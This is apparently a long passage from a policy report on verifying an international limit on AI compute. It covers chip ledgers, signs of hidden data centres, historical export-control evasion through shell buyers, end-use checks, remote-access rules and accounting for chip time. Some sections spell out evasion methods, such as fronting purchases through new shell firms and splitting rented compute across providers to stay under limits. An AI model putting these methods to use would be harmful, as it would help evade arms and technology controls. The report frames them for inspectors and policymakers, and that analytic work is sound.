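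In practice the ledger would contain errors, because chips break, sit in customs warehouses, return to the factory for repair and get counted twice when one company buys another. If the world had 10 million AI chips and the ledger were off by 2 per cent, 200,000 chips would be unaccounted for, and a state could use them to fill one of the world's larger data centres.

Errors in the records distort the total far more when they all run in the same direction. Suppose the 10 million chips left the factories in 10,000 consignments of 1,000, and each record is wrong by about 20 chips. If clerks are as likely to count too many as too few, most of the mistakes cancel, and the typical error in the total is only 20 × √10,000 = 2,000 chips. If every record errs in the same direction, the total is off by the full 200,000. Inspectors should therefore worry most about entries that an owner has a reason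 to consistently overstate or understate.

Owners can hide material by reporting it as lost. In 1977 Iran imported 50 kilograms of uranium dioxide, and it later told the IAEA that 13.1 kilograms had been lost in processing. The IAEA learned in 2003 that about 6.9 kilograms of that material had gone into a reactor, and that Iranian scientists had then extracted plutonium from part of it. An owner of chips could similarly report working ones as broken. Avellar cites a failure rate of about 0.45 per cent a year, at which 45,000 of 10 million chips would fail each year. Owners who claimed 2 per cent could hide 155,000 working chips. The remedy is to make owners hand over each dead chip before anyone removes it from the ledger, which is much easier than recovering uranium from waste.

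The opening stock is a bigger problem, because smugglers may already have moved more than 450,000 chips into China. If inspectors begin with the stocks that owners declare today, those chips will be missing from both the opening stock and the later counts, so the books will still balance every year.

Inspectors could start from chip factories' old production records instead of the owners' declarations. UNSCOM similarly took its count of the 819 Scud missiles supplied to Iraq from the Soviet side. Smuggled chips would then show up as a gap between the number produced and the number declared, but so would chips that owners had scrapped years ago without keeping a receipt.

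Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company produces most of the advanced AI chips that American firms design, and three companies produce most of the high-speed memory that goes into them, so inspectors could compare chip production records with memory delivery records. If each chip uses eight stacks of memory, 10 million chips need 80 million stacks. Deliveries of 84 million would leave enough memory for another 500,000 chips, and someone would have to account for the surplus. A chipmaker would need the memory companies' help to falsify its output without creating such a mismatch.

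This works only for factories whose records inspectors can see. China makes its own AI chips, and a government that wanted a secret stock could order a domestic factory to under-report its output. UNSCOM could check Iraq's claims because the supplier was another country, which had no reason to protect Iraq. If the cheating government also controls the supplier, inspectors would have to watch the factory itself or track the foreign machines and materials it depends on.

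### Clues to a hidden data centre

Inspectors can use a gap in the ledger to work out how many chips to look for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that intelligence and police agencies find the chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to sites a state has not declared). How well these methods would work depends heavily on the size of the site. The figures below assume ten kilowatts for each eight-chip server and exclude cooling.

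| Clue | 100,000 chips in one place | 1,000 chips in one place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 125 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes | 1.25 megawatts, as much as 1,000 homes |
| Heat | Rows of cooling units, warm in infrared images | A few rooftop units like those on many offices |
| Construction | Usually new halls and a new substation | A floor of an existing building |
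| Specialised suppliers | Large orders for transformers, chillers and network equipment | Orders that any medium-sized firm might place |
| Staff | Hundreds of builders and technicians | Perhaps a dozen people |

Electricity is the hardest of these to do without. An owner can generate it on site, which hides it from the grid operator but requires fuel deliveries or a gas pipeline. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, which the owner has to release somewhere. A cheat's best option is to give the power use another explanation by putting the servers inside a metalworks or beside a declared data centre, much as Iraq passed Tarmiya off as a transformer factory.

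Construction is visible for only a year or two, but archived satellite images preserve a record of it. The organisers at Menzingen found 109 archived images of the base from a single company, going back to 2001. Podvig argues that such archives make it virtually impossible to conceal major past building work at known storage sites. They are less help at first with unknown sites, because analysts must suspect a place before they search its past images. Software that compares images of a whole country could narrow the search, though it would also flag a great many warehouses.

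Suppliers and staff can reveal things that cameras can't, such as where a company delivered transformers or what an electrician saw inside a hall. Baker and colleagues therefore treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six main layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement. Each of these three layers could help to find hidden data centres. They say it is unclear how effective the layers would be, because that depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

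The number of people makes a big difference. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

With 50 people it is about 22 per cent, and with a dozen about 6 per cent. The calculation treats each person's decision as independent. In a police state everyone may be afraid of the same thing, which would lower the true figures.

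### Large sites and small ones

There is a strong case that inspectors would find a very large site. A state hiding 100,000 chips in one place has to obtain them without leaving a gap in the ledger, build or convert the halls in view of satellites, supply as much electricity as a small city uses, get rid of the heat, and keep hundreds of people quiet. It has to keep all of this hidden for as long as the site operates, and a slip in any part could give inspectors the one good clue they need, provided they have the right to follow it up. Commercial satellites and trade databases also give them far more information than the IAEA had in 1991.

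Iraq is the main reason to doubt that large hidden projects are found quickly. Some 27,000 people worked on its nuclear programme, yet inspectors missed it for about a decade, partly because they had no right to look beyond declared sites. American intelligence agencies had no such limit, but they overlooked the calutrons because they expected more modern enrichment technology. Analysts who searched only for buildings that resembled commercial data centres could make the same mistake, since a government willing to waste money might use older chips, inefficient cooling or an underground hall. Large size is therefore a reason to expect that a site will be found within a few years, but a weaker reason to expect that it will be found before it has done useful work.

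Small sites would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities, a strict limit they chose because small groups of chips add up. Sixteen chips fit in two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, less than many restaurant kitchens, so no satellite would pick them out. Even 1,000 chips could sit in an ordinary company's server room, where the power bill, the cooling and the technicians would all have an innocent explanation. If inspectors were on their way, the owner could move the chips in a van and leave no traces for a laboratory to detect.

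At a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, a site with 1,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. A site with 16 would take about five years.

However, spreading chips across more sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. To hide 100,000 chips in groups of 1,000, a state needs 100 sites, each with its own landlord, power supply and staff. If inspectors had only a 1 per cent chance of finding any particular site in a year, and the sites were unconnected, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. At 5 per cent per site, the chance of finding at least one would be above 99 per cent. The sites would probably be connected, because the same people would have bought the servers, and sites that train one model together need fast links between them.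 An inspector who found one site could ask who had installed the servers and where else they had worked.

A cheat who needs only one or two small sites avoids this problem. Outside observation offers little protection against such sites, so inspectors would depend on an insider or on a ledger accurate enough to reveal 1,000 missing chips among 10 million, a discrepancy of 0.01 per cent.

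## How have shell buyers escaped export controls?

If a state wants AI chips for a hidden data centre and export controls stop it from buying them in its own name, it needs a company to pose as the end user. Shell companies have done this for other controlled goods for decades.

An application for an American export licence names the buyer, any intermediaries and the end user, and describes what the goods are for. Officials check the names against lists of suspect companies, and any licence they issue covers only those parties and that use. Many goods need no licence for export to friendly countries, as long as the seller has no reason to believe that the buyer will pass them on to someone barred from receiving them.

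Resale through distributors weakens export controls. Each invoice may be accurate, but the manufacturer never sees the last one, and the licence doesn't name the final buyer. American law still applies to the final sale, but officials usually have no record of it.

### A computer for South Africa

In the early 1980s, universities and factories commonly used the VAX, a minicomputer made by Digital Equipment Corporation. It was also powerful enough for military work, so the United States would not let the Soviet Union buy one.

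Richard Mueller, a West German businessman, had been supplying the Soviet Union with electronics for more than a decade when he was put on a government list of forbidden high-technology customers in 1981. According to Time, he still bought two new VAX computers from Digital's West German subsidiary between then and 1983. He ordered them through a firm he controlled, Deutsche Integrated Time, so his name was not on the order. American officials assumed that both computers had gone east but could not prove it.

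For a larger VAX, the paperwork named a research company in South Africa, which Mueller also controlled. Digital delivered the equipment there, as its licence allowed. Someone then loaded it onto the *Elgaren*, a Swedish container ship bound for Hamburg and Sweden.

American officials warned West Germany one day before the ship was due in Hamburg for a seven-hour stop. Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* reports that a judge refused a search warrant because the evidence was too thin, and that customs officers could board only after three appeal judges overruled the decision while the ship was still in port. In Regan (1983), *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan*, the US Treasury secretary thanked the West German finance minister for detaining the cargo on 9 November.

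More crates had already reached Sweden. Police and customs officers watched four of them in the port of Helsingborg over a weekend (The Press, *Computer probe*, 1983) and stopped them on the Monday, an hour before they were due to leave (The Christian Science Monitor, *News In Brief*). The South African licence would have looked valid to anyone who read it. The tip about the ship exposed the scheme, but it came so late that it could have been useless if one more judge had been unsympathetic.

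Mueller was not unusual. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes William Casey, the director of central intelligence, on "sophisticated international diversion operations" in which foreign buyers who looked legitimate acquired goods, which front organisations then moved to the Soviet Union.

### Centrifuge parts for Dubai

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya wanted 10,000 centrifuges, and Khan's associates divided the manufacturing among workshops in several countries so that no supplier saw the whole machine.

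One supplier was Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company known as SCOPE. It had a contract worth about $3.4 million to make precision aluminium parts for a customer that was, on paper, a trading company in Dubai. SCOPE said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police broadly accepted this. Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law at the time, so there was no licence application for an official to question. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom the network had placed in the factory, took back the drawings as soon as the workers had finished with them.

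SCOPE sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. American and British intelligence had been watching the network for years and knew when the last consignment was loaded onto a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, bound for Libya. In early October the owner sent the ship to Taranto, Italy, at the request of the American and German governments, and officials there removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Libya, which was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December.

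Tinner later told Swiss television that he had tipped off the CIA about the shipment. An insider could identify which crates on which ship held parts for Libya, information that no document contained. But the search at Taranto missed a container of centrifuge parts from another supplier. It reached Tripoli in March 2004, and the inspectors learned of it because the Libyans, who were cooperating by then, reported it.

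### New traders after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned the sale to Russia of a wide range of electronics, including many ordinary chips that Russian factories put into missiles and drones. These chips cost a few dollars each and pass through thousands of distributors. According to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses applications to send high-risk goods to Russia and Belarus, so its analysts look mainly for goods that may be travelling there through other countries.

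Azu International, a wholesaler of computer products in Istanbul, registered in March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its suppliers' papers showed sales to a Turkish firm, and most such goods needed no licence for sale to Turkey. Reuters found from Russian customs records that Azu sent at least $20 million of components, some of them American, to Russia in the seven months after it registered. The United States put sanctions on Azu in April 2023, more than a year after its registration.

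Based on this pattern, BIS and the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, asked banks in May 2023 to look out for customers that traded in the electronics Russia most needed for weapons, were based outside the countries applying the sanctions, and had been founded after 24 February 2022. None of these traits is illegal, but the combination is rare among honest firms. FinCEN later reviewed 333 reports that banks had filed between June 2022 and July 2023 and found nearly $1 billion of suspicious transactions. A suspicious payment doesn't prove a violation, so the total is a better measure of how much banks can detect than of how much reached Russia.

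### Which leads were worth most?

In the VAX and Khan cases, officials intercepted the goods because someone had told them where to look. The post-2022 trade was spread across too many small sellers and buyers for officials to rely on such tips, and the useful leads came from the records those sellers and buyers left behind.

| Lead | What it exposed | Its main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tips and insiders | The VAX on the *Elgaren*; the parts for Libya | Officials cannot order one when they need it |
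| Bank and customs records | Azu's shipments to Russia | They usually arrive after the goods have gone |
| Company age and ownership | Traders founded just after the invasion | An old company, or one with a hidden owner, looks normal |
| Interception | Proof of what was in the crates | It needs another lead first, and can miss a container |

AI chips are harder to trace than centrifuge parts but easier than cheap electronics. A large order of servers is valuable and bulky enough for investigators to follow one shipment, as they did with the VAX. But they can lose track of a few hundred chips among resellers, in which case the best evidence is likely to be the buyer's age, ownership and payments.

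### What end-use checks have found

The table doesn't include end-use checks because none of the three schemes was discovered through one. The Commerce Department runs such checks, and the State Department runs a smaller programme, Blue Lantern, for exports of weapons and other military equipment.

The Commerce Department has a poor record of checking goods after they are shipped to China. Its Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 642 post-shipment checks approved for China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, against 9.3 million exports, or about one check for every 14,600 exports. That ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because most of the exports were ordinary goods that did not need inspection. But the auditors also found 99 approved checks still open in the computer system. Officers had never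 carried out 23 of them, on goods worth $1.75 million, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, the bureau had failed to put companies with bad results on its watch list, so they could have kept buying without extra scrutiny.

BIS managers learned of all this from the auditors. The computer system cannot flag overdue checks, so a supervisor has to open each record to find them. A smuggler who fails a visit may therefore face no consequences for years, and that delay matters as much as the chance of failing.

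Host governments also decide how many checks happen. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the year after, when BIS began threatening to blacklist firms whose governments blocked visits. Staffing is the other limit. In 2024 BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Agents from the United States and embassy staff also make visits. In a review of firearms exports, the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told Commerce to address staffing gaps and potentially conflicting duties in this work. Funding is set to grow. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the bureau's defence-related spending at $239 million, about twice the 2024 figure.

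Blue Lantern's results look much worse than Commerce's at first sight. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the programme's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives an unfavourable rate of 27 per cent for fiscal year 2025, down from more than a third the year before. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report* gives 30 per cent for 2022. Only about 6 per cent of Commerce's checks relating to Russia and Belarus were unfavourable.

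Much of the difference comes from the labels. If a company refuses to cooperate, Blue Lantern calls the case unfavourable, whereas Commerce calls it unverified. Adding Commerce's two bad ratings together gives a fairer comparison:

| Programme | Fiscal year | Checks completed | Not favourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce, Russia and Belarus | 2022 | 174 | 18% |
| Commerce, Russia and Belarus | 2023 | 502 | 20% |
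| Blue Lantern | 2022 | 226 | 30% |
| Blue Lantern | 2024 | 341 | More than a third |
| Blue Lantern | 2025 | More than 350 | 27% |

Refusal to cooperate was the most common problem in Blue Lantern's 2025 cases, with 55 instances. In 20 cases, officials could not confirm that the foreign party had ordered or received the goods. In nine, they could not confirm that the foreign party existed, and only these nine involve shell companies in the plainest sense. Five cases involved insecure storage, which is a security fault rather than diversion.

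The programme started 466 checks in fiscal year 2018 and 187 in 2019, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*. In 2025 it started more than 390, and its watch list of about 295,000 names produced 173,514 matches with licence applications, or about 440 for each check.

### Why the failure rate is not the smuggling rate

Officials choose shipments that already look suspicious, so they should find more problems than they would in a random sample. Their findings therefore don't show that a quarter of all American arms exports are diverted.

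How much more depends on how good they are at choosing. Suppose a share *r* of all shipments would fail a check, and analysts are *k* times as likely to select a failing shipment as a sound one. The failure rate among the shipments they check is

*f* = *kr* / (*kr* + 1 − *r*)

When 27 per cent of checked shipments fail (*f*), the share of all shipments that would fail depends on *k*, which is how many times as often analysts select smugglers as honest buyers. That share is about 3.6 per cent if *k* is 10 and about 0.7 per cent if *k* is 50. If smugglers look so ordinary that analysts select them only half as often as honest buyers, it is 43 per cent. Nobody has measured *k*, so the published failure rates are consistent with almost any amount of smuggling.

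The inspector general's Russia audit gives some reason to doubt that *k* is high at Commerce. Most of the specialists interviewed for the audit did not know about BIS's own guide to choosing high-risk shipments or did not use it. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One looked back 12 months and another five years, and none had carried out a risk assessment.

Year-to-year changes in the rate are hard to interpret. Blue Lantern's unfavourable rate may have fallen because buyers are behaving better, as the law firm's title suggests, but the programme also started about a third more checks in 2025, and the extra ones may have been on less suspicious shipments. The regional figures are even less reliable. The rate for South and Central Asia rose from 17 to 50 per cent, but the region accounted for only 4 per cent of new checks, or about 16.

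If BIS checked 300 randomly chosen chip shipments each year and 3 per cent failed, it would know the failure rate to within about two percentage points. Most of those visits would find nothing, and the office has few people abroad to make them, but without them it cannot tell whether its targeting works. The failure rate would still miss buyers who staged the visit well. Prosecutors say that when a Commerce officer came to see the dummy servers in December 2025, the fixer who had prepared them answered questions while posing as "Michael" from the customer's law firm.

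### Knowing the customer

Supermicro had sold through a third country before. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that between 2001 and 2003 the company made six shipments of servers and other equipment that a distributor in Dubai passed on to Iran. Supermicro stated in its export declarations that no licence was necessary. BIS alleged that a senior sales director knew of the embargo or had reason to know of it.

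Supermicro pleaded guilty in the Iran case in 2006 and set up an export compliance programme. It paid fines totalling $454,727 to three government departments, which the sentencing memo called sufficient to deter other companies from similar crimes. The fines look small compared with the business later at stake. By fiscal year 2024, the Southeast Asian customer in the 2026 indictment was Supermicro's eleventh-largest, with purchases of $99.7 million. The two cases show that the basic method has needed little change. They do not show a continuous policy, because the government did not charge any of the founders in the Iran case and Supermicro is not a defendant in the current one.

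In a study published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in July 2026, Avellar proposes that exporters run "enhanced Know-Your-Customer checks". They would use specialised software to search company filings and other public information for links between a customer and restricted firms. They would also compare the declared use of the chips with the customer's line of business. Both checks could be in place within about a year without many more officials.

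The proposal does fairly well when applied to the historical cases. A search of company records might have connected Mueller with Deutsche Integrated Time, unless he had hidden behind a nominee. Azu's registration date was public. Comparing the purchase with the buyer's line of business should at least have raised questions about the Indian pharmaceutical company that reportedly supplied Russia with AI chips, although the company could have given a plausible answer, since drug companies do use AI. The checks would have been weakest against SCOPE's customer in Dubai, an ordinary trading company buying what looked like ordinary metalwork.

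Avellar acknowledges that screening a buyer before a sale does not reveal what happens afterwards. Screening also depends on the seller wanting to know the answer. The proposal allows for independent auditors accredited by BIS, which would help with reluctant sellers, but no such accreditation exists yet.

A listed company can avoid restrictions by setting up a subsidiary whose name is on no list, much as Mueller did, unless the restrictions also cover the firms it owns. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to firms that listed companies own by half or more. Two months later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, with the option of extending the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rules for advanced chips have been stricter. Exporters need a licence to send them to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US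 arms embargo, wherever the company operates, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026).

Front companies can also have chips made to order. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC made the chips to a customer's design, so no one had to divert finished chips from a legitimate buyer. The lead came from TechInsights, a research firm that took apart a Huawei AI processor in 2024 and found a TSMC-made chip inside. Inspectors could use the same approach elsewhere, since it is hard to explain away a chip in the wrong product with paperwork.

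### When the chips stay put

A company that cannot buy chips can rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, for example. An inspector there would find that every server is present, works and has the correct serial number, and a ping-based location check would show each chip where it should be, so the end-use check would probably be favourable.

For years, Chinese companies could also legally rent data centres abroad without a shell. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Megaspeed, the Singapore firm under investigation for allegedly diverting chips, also supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump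 administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce agents and Singaporean police visited its premises in June 2025. Inspectors who see the servers on such a visit can tell whether they have been diverted, but not who is using them.

The licence requirement in the November 2026 rule depends on who will use the computing power. It applies when a data centre will supply companies from Macau or the embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers. Morrison Foerster points out that the limit also applies to "linked data centers" (sites that share work over a network), so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one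 customer's work over several buildings.

The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit. Its owner needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". As with blocked end-use checks, the United States threatens to withhold the next shipment because its officials cannot enter a Malaysian data centre and disconnect a customer.

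BIS requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly. An earlier rule (Federal Register, 2026) similarly requires buyers in China who receive certain advanced chips under licence to screen their own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users, so BIS relies on Chinese companies to turn away Chinese customers.

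A seller breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and it does not excuse a company that avoids finding out. But a data centre that asks reasonable questions and receives convincing lies has probably not broken the rule, so a disguised customer has good reason to put effort into its lies.

The obvious disguise is a company in a third country with local directors and no visible Chinese parent. Such a company could also rent 2,000 chips and let someone else use them. The rule forbids both direct and indirect access, but the data centre knows only its own customer, just as a chip manufacturer knows only its distributor. Reselling computing time leaves even less evidence than reselling chips, because there is no shipment for customs to inspect and the real user can be gone by the next day.

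Shell buyers could also exploit the licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion, because BIS exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent if the exporter files certain reports. An American parent company can now help a buyer avoid the requirement. The straw purchasers in Operation Gatekeeper were useful for much the same reason.

Some of the older leads, such as payments, still apply to a rented data centre. A new company with little revenue that spends millions of dollars a month on computing should interest a bank. CSIS compares the duty of cloud providers to that of banks, which must verify their customers. Shell companies routinely open bank accounts despite those checks, and they could get past a cloud provider's checks too. But a cloud provider has an advantage over a chip exporter because it deals with its customer every day. It can see which accounts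 control the machines, where the data goes, and whether a customer who said it needed 50 servers for film animation is now using 500. Avellar's checks on declared use would be more valuable here if providers repeated them throughout the contract instead of running them only at the start.

Providers cannot easily tell how much computing a customer rents from their competitors. At the realistic chip speed assumed earlier, a company that stayed just below the limit at one data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days. Scher and colleagues would ban training above that number of operations. By renting from three unconnected providers, the company could run three such jobs at once, each apparently within the rule. BIS could detect this only if providers reported large customers and their owners' names to a common register, or if inspectors could check the work itself.

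## Can inspectors verify what computers are used for?

The United States has tried before to control how computers are used after they are sold. In the 1980s and 1990s, it attached conditions to exports of supercomputers, which could forecast the weather or help design nuclear weapons. A buyer could keep a supercomputer where it had promised to and still use it for a forbidden purpose.

### A weather computer in Delhi

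India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that it would be used for weapons work or that its technology would reach the Soviet Union, and talks stalled for a year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that the two sides had a tentative deal. The United States had apparently dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be allowed to inspect it without warning, both of which India had said would infringe its sovereignty.

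The US and Indian governments signed an agreement in October 1987. India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24 but settled for the single-processor XMP-14 in a $20 million deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Selling the weaker model was itself a safeguard because it limited the harm that misuse could do.

The other conditions were strict. Jagdish Shukla, the meteorologist who set up the computer, recalled that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter its room, according to ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*. *Cray Customer Service*, Clark's memoir of 36 years at the company, says the export licence required physical security and the weather centre paid for a platoon of soldiers. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) says the machine stayed under direct American security until 1994.

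Guards could stop people from stealing the computer or copying its parts, but a scientist does not have to enter the room to run a program, so the safeguards also had to control who used the machine and for what. There is some evidence that they did. In May 1992 the Indian press complained that "American highhandedness" had kept engineers off the computer when they needed urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited the story as proof that its safeguards worked, according to Auerbach's 1993 article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray had a motive to say so because it wanted to sell India a second machine, but the newspapers had no reason to exaggerate how well the safeguards worked, so the story is fairly credible. It does not show whether approved weather scientists ever used the computer for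 anything besides weather research.

The second sale collapsed in December 1992, after officials in Washington had argued about safeguards for two years. By then Indian engineers had built their own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, commercially available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. An engineer who had moved to Cray's side of the business told Martin and Raghuram that the Param gave inexact and unstable results on a weather program. Even so, India could use it for nuclear work without asking anyone. Strict conditions on use can push a buyer towards machines that no inspector will see. A country that makes its own AI chips has the same option.

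Networks made the conditions harder to enforce. When Cray wanted to sell a machine to Israel, one American official objected that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. Cray thought that a weapons designer would avoid a shared machine for fear of exposing secret data. This persuaded the Department of Energy to approve the Cray, but the department opposed selling smaller computers, on which scientists could do bomb work in-house with less risk of detection.

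### Who reads the logs?

The Commerce Department eventually standardised its usual conditions. Under BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the buyer promises not to use the computer for nuclear explosives, missiles or other listed purposes. The computer must run software that records who uses it, and the buyer's security staff must approve the users, inspect programs where necessary and keep the logs for at least two years. Remote access needs US permission. US officials can visit on short notice to analyse the programs, read the logs and check the users.

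These powers are close to what an inspector of AI chips would want, but the officials who had them made little use of them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that Commerce staff said they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring, and considered the plans ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

In China, IBM assigned Zaphiris Christidis, an employee who was tuning weather programs for the China Meteorological Administration, to monitor supercomputer use. He told The Next Platform, a trade publication, that he became "sort of like a supercomputer policeman". Every three months he went through the usage logs, which listed each program's name and run time, and sorted the jobs by user and application. He sent a report to IBM's Washington office, which passed it to the U.S. government. He never saw anything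 suspicious.

Christidis had a big advantage over a visiting official because he knew what weather forecasting looked like. A forecasting centre runs much the same programs every day, so a large unfamiliar job should stand out. But a log records the name the user chose for a program, and Christidis pointed out that nobody would name a file "NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe". His employer also wanted to sell China more computers, which gave it a reason to prefer clean reports. The clean reports are reasonable evidence about that machine but not about China's other computers, and a sensible weapons designer would have used one of those instead.

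*Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* of the US Export Administration Regulations, as it stood in August 2026, still requires a signed safeguard plan with licence applications for high-performance computers going to certain countries. Its separate clauses on AI chips call for a purchase order and the total computing power, but do not mention usage logs.

### What Congress's inspections could establish

In 1996 the US government let companies export many more supercomputers without a licence, provided they judged the buyer to be civilian. Seventeen machines then went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded with a November 1997 law that required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above a certain speed that was exported to any of 50 countries of concern.

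GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that officials had checked 104 of the 390 exported computers that the law covered in the first year. These included only one of the 191 computers in China, compared with 103 of the 199 elsewhere. China had refused visits to machines shipped before a June 1998 agreement, and most of the later shipments lacked a Chinese certificate that the agreement required.

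The department reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable. During another check, an official discovered that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. That check was not counted among the 104 because the investigation was still open, so the success rate left out the programme's most important result.

The instructions for these visits sensibly required officials to record the computer's serial number, look for upgrades, ask who had remote access, and judge whether the work matched the stated purpose and whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. These checks can expose a careless cheat, but they don't show what the computer is calculating.

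Laboratory experts from the Department of Energy told GAO that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. They doubted that visiting officials could tell, partly because the officials had no computer training. Specialists could find out by examining the data inside the machine, but this would be costly and intrusive. *Export Controls* (Johnson 2000), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, states that the usual visits "do not verify computer end use". The visits were still useful for showing that a machine had not gone elsewhere.

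Training had not improved much by 2004, when GAO's *Export Controls* examined controlled exports of all kinds. Three-quarters of the officials who had made checks said they lacked technical training in key technologies. Of the companies the auditors contacted, 36 per cent said officials had not asked about the licence conditions or tried to verify them. Only five of the 25 companies the auditors visited had a copy of the conditions, so some of the others may have broken them unknowingly.

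### A feed plant and four laboratories

Biological weapons inspectors have faced the same difficulty in factories. A fermenter that grows microbes for animal feed can also grow anthrax, so finding one is weak evidence of a weapons program.

Iraq's Al Hakam plant, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, was its main factory for biological weapons. Iraq declared it as an animal-feed plant, and UNSCOM inspectors first visited in 1991. The buildings were unusually far apart and the fences unusually strong for a feed plant, but the equipment fit the cover story. Inspectors returned repeatedly but could not disprove it.

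The decisive evidence came from import records. Suppliers' information showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, in 1988. Iraq said that its hospitals needed it for diagnostic tests, but they used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them nearly two centuries. It had also come in large drums instead of the small packs that hospitals buy. About 17 tonnes had disappeared, which Iraq blamed on looters.

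UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraq had probably bought the growth medium for weapons. On 1 July, almost four years after the first visit, Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. It denied putting them into weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel's defection forced it to say more. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

In the Soviet case, inspectors visited after an insider disclosed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a huge weapons programme inside the supposedly civilian agency. American and British experts then obtained permission to visit four of its sites in January 1991. The Soviets had plenty of time to clean the laboratories and remove equipment.

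The visitors still found things that medical research could not easily explain. In a dark test chamber at Obolensk, south of Moscow, they saw by torchlight that the steel door was dented. Their hosts blamed the builders, but the dents looked like explosion damage. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, a technician mentioned work on smallpox, which the institute was not supposed to have. Senior staff quickly corrected him.

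The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but without proof that would satisfy the Soviet government. Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat deputy director who had helped host them, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the cover-up from the Soviet side. The visits were most useful for testing what Pasechnik had said. A team without his account might have accepted the explanation for the door.

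The same chips can design a medicine or a toxin without any visible difference, so an AI data centre has no equivalent of the dented doors. But every large calculation uses up chip time, much as growing bacteria uses up growth medium, and the owner cannot store that time or buy it back later.

### Accounting for chip time

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed, and an owner declares 10,000 AI chips. Those chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the realistic speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a banned run would need about 700,000 chip-hours. Inspectors must therefore account for more than 90 per cent of the month's chip time to rule one out.

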